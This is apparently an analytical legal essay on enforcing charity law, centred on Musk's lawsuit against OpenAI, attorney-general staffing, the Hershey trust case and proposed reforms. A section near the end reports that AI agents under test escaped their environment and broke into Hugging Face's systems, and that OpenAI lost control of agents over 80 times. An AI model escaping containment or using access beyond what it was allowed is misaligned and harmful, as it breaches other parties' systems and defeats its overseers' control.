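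The same month, in its motion for summary judgment (2025), OpenAI asked the judge to decide the charitable-trust claim without a trial, arguing that Musk had no standing and that there was no trust for him to enforce. In January, Gonzalez Rogers (2026) rejected both arguments in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. She held that Musk could sue as the settlor of the alleged trust, because California courts have generally followed the current Restatement.

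OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had given the money indirectly, through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity and through YC.org, a charity that collected donations for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. A donor to a donor-advised fund takes a tax deduction immediately and later recommends which charities should receive the money. The fund owns the money in the meantime and may ignore the recommendation. The judge held that Musk still had standing because he had recommended the gifts and the funds had made them. She reasoned that a large share of charitable trusts would otherwise be much harder to enforce. Her ruling is practical, since Vanguard has little reason to sue over a grant that someone else chose, but it treats Musk as the donor of money he no longer owned under his own agreements.

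The order also addressed whether section 5142 could apply to OpenAI's nonprofit, a Delaware corporation. This was close to the question Bonta's agreement with OpenAI had avoided. Gonzalez Rogers held that California law applied because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in the state, worked mainly there, and had allegedly breached its duties there. She found that Musk met the section's test through his special interest and an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", a generous reading of a statute that requires a reversionary, contractual or property interest. Musk would probably have failed in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery held in the Howard Hughes case that only the attorney general may enforce a charitable trust.

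Even with standing, Musk still had to prove that he had attached conditions to his gifts. He stated one most clearly in a September 2017 email, which said that he would stop funding OpenAI unless it made a firm commitment to remain a nonprofit. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But Musk had already made most of his quarterly gifts of $5 million, and it is hard to attach a condition to money already given. For the earlier gifts, he had to rely on OpenAI's founding documents, which said it would "seek to" open-source its technology. The judge left the dispute for trial.

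Gonzalez Rogers later split the trial into liability and remedies phases and made the jury's role advisory, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict as her own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Neither she nor the jury decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one.

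### Time limits

Fortune (2026) reported that Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue OpenAI for unjust enrichment. Each period starts when the plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Musk filed in August 2024, so his charitable-trust claim was too late if he should have known of the breach before August 2021.

Musk said he did not understand what was happening until 2023, when Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion, but the record contained several earlier warnings. He testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017. Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020, Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. His best answer was that the announcements left out the most important facts, such as how much the nonprofit had transferred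 to the new company. Altman had also told him that investors knew they should "never expect a profit".

This rule is hard on the donors who are best placed to sue. Donors close enough to a charity to have evidence of a breach will usually have had early warning of it, and they have reasons to wait if the charity changes gradually. If they sue at the first sign of trouble, the charity may not yet have committed a breach.

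Section 12596 of the California Government Code gives the attorney general ten years to sue after a claim arises. The state could therefore have until 2029 to sue over OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets. Bonta's promise not to object concerned the 2025 recapitalization, and the jury's finding was about what Musk knew. The longer period makes sense for an office that supervises more than 110,000 charities and may learn of a problem late.

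The time limit for a donor's suit does not start to run while a breach is truly hidden, and Musk lost because the jury thought he had reason to know of the one he alleged. The ruling therefore gives more protection to a charity that changes course in public while its donors hesitate than to one that hides the change. After the verdict Musk wrote that the judge had given out a license to loot charities "if you can keep the looting quiet for a few years" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but he has this backward, at least for donors.

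Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that his lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May. The judge suggested that the appeal would be hard to win. The date by which Musk should have known of the breach is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Even if he wins, the likely result is another trial. In July he won an order that could revive his separate antitrust claims, as Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*.

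### Harassment and donor control

The usual objection to letting more people sue is that they would harass charities. Another worry is that the largest donors would use the threat of a lawsuit to control the charity. Musk's case gives this some support. He owns a competing AI company, which joined him as a plaintiff, and he asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages and for Altman's removal from the board. In February 2018 he had proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, which would provide it with cash.

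In *Turner*, Guerrero answered the harassment objection to suits by directors. Directors are few, they owe the charity a duty when they file, any money they recover goes to the charity, and they cannot collect legal fees unless they win. This answer works less well for donors, who are more numerous and owe the charity nothing. The better safeguard for donor suits is to make donors prove a specific condition that the charity accepted. A court that enforces such a condition holds the charity to its promise without letting the donor run it.

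Narrow standing has a drawback too, because it leaves some breaches unchallenged. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the verdict shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce nonprofit rules. The verdict does show this, since few donors could afford to take a case as far as Musk did.

But Musk's suit also brought out facts that the attorneys general had not published. OpenAI's representative testified that the nonprofit had moved "substantially all" of its intellectual property and all its employees to the for-profit company after that company was created in 2019. The nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after investors had reached a cap of more than $250 billion. The two attorneys general may well have learned the same things in their reviews. Under Connecticut's rule in *Herzog*, Musk's charitable-trust claim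 would probably have ended before trial, and the public might not have learned these facts until one of the attorneys general sued.

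## How well attorneys general enforce, and proposed remedies

Nobody has good figures on how often attorneys general enforce charity law, because most investigations stay confidential and many end in a letter or a quiet settlement. The number of people who do the work is better documented.

### Staff

The main count of charity regulators dates from 2013 and 2014, when researchers from Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute surveyed the offices that oversee charities in 56 jurisdictions (the states, the District of Columbia and five territories). They also reviewed the jurisdictions' laws and interviewed officials at 39 of the offices. *State Regulation and Enforcement in the Charitable Sector* (Lott, Boris and colleagues, 2016) reported about 355 regulators in 48 jurisdictions, including accountants, investigators and support staff as well as lawyers.

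Jurisdictions had an average of about seven charity staff, but most had far fewer. Fifteen had less than one full-time position, and another ten had fewer than three. The nine jurisdictions with ten or more staff probably employed over half of the total. In a small office, the person responsible for charities is likely to handle consumer cases too and has little chance to become an expert in charity law. Staffing had changed little since the 2008 recession, but Lott and colleagues point out that most offices had few staff to cut.

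According to the Urban Institute's *Regulation of Nonprofits and Philanthropy Project*, the project updated its collection of state laws in 2019 and held a symposium on data and technology in 2021. It does not appear to have counted staff again.

The survey kept its respondents anonymous, so it gives no figure for California. In *Turner* (2021), a state appeals court put the number of charities registered there at nearly 114,000. If all 355 regulators in the country had worked only on California, each would have had about 320 charities. With a hypothetical staff of 50, each person would have about 2,280 charities and would need about ten years to spend one working day on each.

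These ratios overstate the problem somewhat, since most charities are small and an office needs to look closely only at the suspicious ones. But to find those, it relies on complaints, news reports and what charities say about themselves. Goodwin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts*, considers it virtually impossible for attorneys general to monitor how each charity uses gifts made for a specific purpose, which leaves most charities on the honor system.

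In the same survey, 62% of the officials interviewed named fundraising abuses as a common area of enforcement, while 36% named the enforcement of trusts and 36% named governance. Nearly all the offices wrote letters to charities and 88% reached settlements, but 79% also used injunctions or other formal litigation. These percentages don't measure how often an office used each method, so an office that had sought one injunction in five years could count the same as one that sought ten a year.

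A later Urban Institute analysis of the same data found that staffing was related to the scope of an office's outreach and enforcement. This doesn't prove that hiring more people would increase enforcement, because a state that cares about charities may both hire more staff and use them more actively.

### Reluctance to sue

More staff would not help if an attorney general is unwilling to bring a case. The boards of large hospitals, universities and museums often include prominent donors and business leaders, whom an elected official has reason not to antagonize. Brody writes that few attorneys general have either the money or the inclination to enforce the law aggressively against charities. She also sees ambivalence among legislators, who set the office's budget.

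A more respectable reason for caution is that a public accusation can frighten off donors, so an attorney general who sues over a minor violation may do more damage to the charity than the violation did. Lott and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why offices settle so many minor matters informally. The argument is much weaker for serious self-dealing, where silence lets donors keep giving to people who misuse their money.

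An attorney general's reluctance to act is hard to measure because outsiders can't easily distinguish it from a shortage of staff or a sensible judgment that the evidence is weak. Reputation is also a poor guide. When Delaware's attorney general began asking about OpenAI's plans, Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) noted that the state was known for a fairly hands-off approach to both companies and nonprofits, but her office then spent a year on the review and hired its own financial adviser.

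### Hershey and local politics

Attorneys general can also enforce too eagerly. In 2002, Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, was running for governor when he went to court to stop the Milton Hershey School Trust from selling control of Hershey Foods. He said on television that his candidacy had nothing to do with the case, but his campaign later ran an advertisement crediting him with saving 6,000 jobs by fighting the sale.

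Fisher won a preliminary injunction and the trustees abandoned the sale. He lost the election and soon afterward took part in a shake-up of the trust's board. The outgoing governor signed a law requiring court approval, with input from the attorney general and the community, before any future sale.

Brody sees this as an example of parochialism, in which state officials treat a charity's assets as belonging to the place where it operates. She thinks charity regulators should concentrate on self-dealing and leave business judgments to the board. Her other examples suggest that the temptation grows with the amount of money. When a for-profit hospital chain agreed to buy Health Midwest, a nonprofit system in the Kansas City area, for $1.125 billion, the attorneys general of Missouri and Kansas fought over the proceeds and ended up with a separate foundation in each state. In New York, legislation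 directed 95% of the proceeds from converting a nonprofit health insurer to the state. Brody concedes that a handful of well-publicized cases may not amount to a trend.

An attorney general who goes too far faces few checks. The charity itself usually prefers to settle, because it could lose donations and staff in a fight. Few private parties have standing to object, which makes overreach as well as inaction hard to challenge.

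In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff estimated the cost of Fisher's intervention. They used an event study, which compares a stock's return around a piece of news with the return expected from the wider market's movement. The difference, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of what the news was worth to investors. Hershey's stock had an abnormal return of more than 25% when news of the possible sale came out, and of nearly minus 12% when the trustees called it off. Klick and Sitkoff estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders as a whole roughly $2.7 billion and the trust roughly $850 million.

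The method measures what investors expected, and nobody knows what a completed sale would have brought. Share prices also don't reflect any harm layoffs would have done to the town. But the $850 million is hard to dismiss because it would have gone to the school, the charity Fisher was supposed to protect.

Fisher's defense was that he was fighting for the people of Hershey and central Pennsylvania. A better defense is that Milton Hershey built the company, the town and the school together, and Brody herself accepts that donors often think locally and that the law should honor their wishes. A sale of control is also very hard to reverse, so it made sense to ask a judge to review it first. These are good reasons for a delay and a hearing, but they don't justify stopping the sale permanently unless the trust's purpose included the town's economy, a question about the trust document that a court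 could have answered directly.

### OpenAI in the year after the deal

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as its second director from outside the PBC's board, as the MOU required. *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website by critics who had written to Bonta in May, accepts that this met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline. It objects that nine of the foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards, including two finance executives who joined in July.

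The critics make a more serious complaint about conflicts of interest. Citing documents from Musk's lawsuit, they list companies that do business with OpenAI and in which its leaders have a personal stake. About two months after the MOU, for example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a company in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. That does not prove a breach, since the terms may have been fair and other directors may have approved them.

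An attorney general would also struggle to challenge such a contract under charity law, because the business belongs to the PBC. The office would have to show that the foundation's directors failed to supervise the company they control, or sue over the foundation's rights as a shareholder. New York's highest court rejected the second kind of suit in *Lefkowitz*. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general instead asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock markets, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

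Most of the states' public action on OpenAI in 2026 has concerned its users and the wider public. By June, 42 attorneys general were investigating the company's record on user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). By November, at least eight states had sued over alleged harm from ChatGPT (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

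In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30 for more information about the security of OpenAI's models. Delaware has also served a subpoena, according to Baker (2026) in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, published on November 2.

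On November 16 Bonta sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It does not cite the Supervision Act. The introduction describes OpenAI as a business that misled its customers and endangered the public, and does not rely on the MOU or a charitable trust. Charity law could still enter the case, because a claim under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices can rest on a violation of another law.

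In October 2025 the California Attorney General announced that the concessions he had secured ensured that "safety will be prioritized". Thirteen months later, his complaint accused OpenAI of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety". The facts he alleges look a lot like a breach of the MOU's rule that safety decisions must follow the mission alone.

He probably had practical reasons for the choice. To prove a breach of the safety rule, he would need evidence of what the directors considered when they made a decision. For an unfair competition claim, he can compare OpenAI's public statements about its safeguards with what happened. The MOU also sets no penalty. The suit asks for court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).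 The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident counted once, the penalty would come to about $200,000 per defendant, but a court that counted misleading statements to users could reach a far larger sum.

If a suit against the foundation leads to penalties, the money will come from the charitable assets that the attorney general is supposed to protect. Even if only the PBC pays, the foundation's shares in it will lose value. A case under charity law could instead seek to remove directors, which would put more of the burden on the people responsible.

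The complaint also casts doubt on how much the MOU's regular meetings reveal. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If he is right, his office could not find out what had gone wrong, even though the MOU gives it a contractual right to meet OpenAI's senior staff every quarter.

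OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports since the incident, had strengthened its safeguards, and would keep working constructively with Bonta's office. The comparison with other labs may help against the nuisance claim, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. It would be weaker still in a charity case, because a charity's directors must serve its purpose whatever its competitors do.

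### Proposed remedies

The simplest answer to a shortage of staff is to make the charity under review pay, as the MOU does for some future reviews of OpenAI. A very small fee would be enough for a large transaction, since 0.01% of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake would be $13 million. But the money comes out of the charity, and an office that can bill someone else has less reason to finish quickly, so the fee needs a cap. An annual charge would also pay for finding breaches that nobody has reported, which a transaction fee would not. An extra $50 from each of California's 114,000 charities would raise $5.7 million, although much of it would come from small volunteer groups that pose little risk.

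Attorneys general could also let more relators sue in the state's name, which would bring in private money and lawyers, though the office would still spend time supervising them. A state could attract more relators by making clear that their legal fees will be paid from the money they recover, which would leave less for the charity. Relator suits don't help when the attorney general doesn't want the case brought.

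Wider private standing does help with that, but it means a charity can no longer rely on a settlement with the state. In *Smithers*, the donor's widow won the right to sue after the attorney general had already settled with the hospital. Goodwin also worries that a donor's restrictions can last forever while a charity's circumstances change. An attorney general can quietly let an outdated restriction lapse, but a donor's family may insist on its exact terms and end up controlling the charity's mission. A time limit on the family's right to sue would reduce this risk. Suits by directors carry much less of it, so extending standing to directors who lost their seats for objecting, as the American Law Institute proposes, seems the safest place to start.

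An independent charity commission would address the political problems more directly. England and Wales have had one since 1853. Commissioners with fixed terms would not be running for governor, and they could specialize in a field that most attorneys general treat as secondary. But the governor or legislature would still choose them, and the legislators who now underfund charity enforcement would set the commission's budget. A state might also end up with two weak offices, each expecting the other to act.

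The Urban Institute's *Why do some states enforce charity regulations more than others?* found that states where another office shares charity regulation with the attorney general had more staff per charity, on average, than states with a single office. But it had no data on how strongly either group of states enforced the law, and the second office usually handles fundraising, so the finding is little evidence of whether a commission would have treated Hershey or OpenAI differently.

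Legislatures have shown limited interest in general reform. In 2011 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model legislation for the states, completed a statute on protecting charitable assets for states with little charity law of their own. According to Lott and colleagues, only Maryland had adopted it by 2016, and Hawaii had adopted one section. Delaware tightened its rules on nonprofit conversions in 2026, but only for health care.
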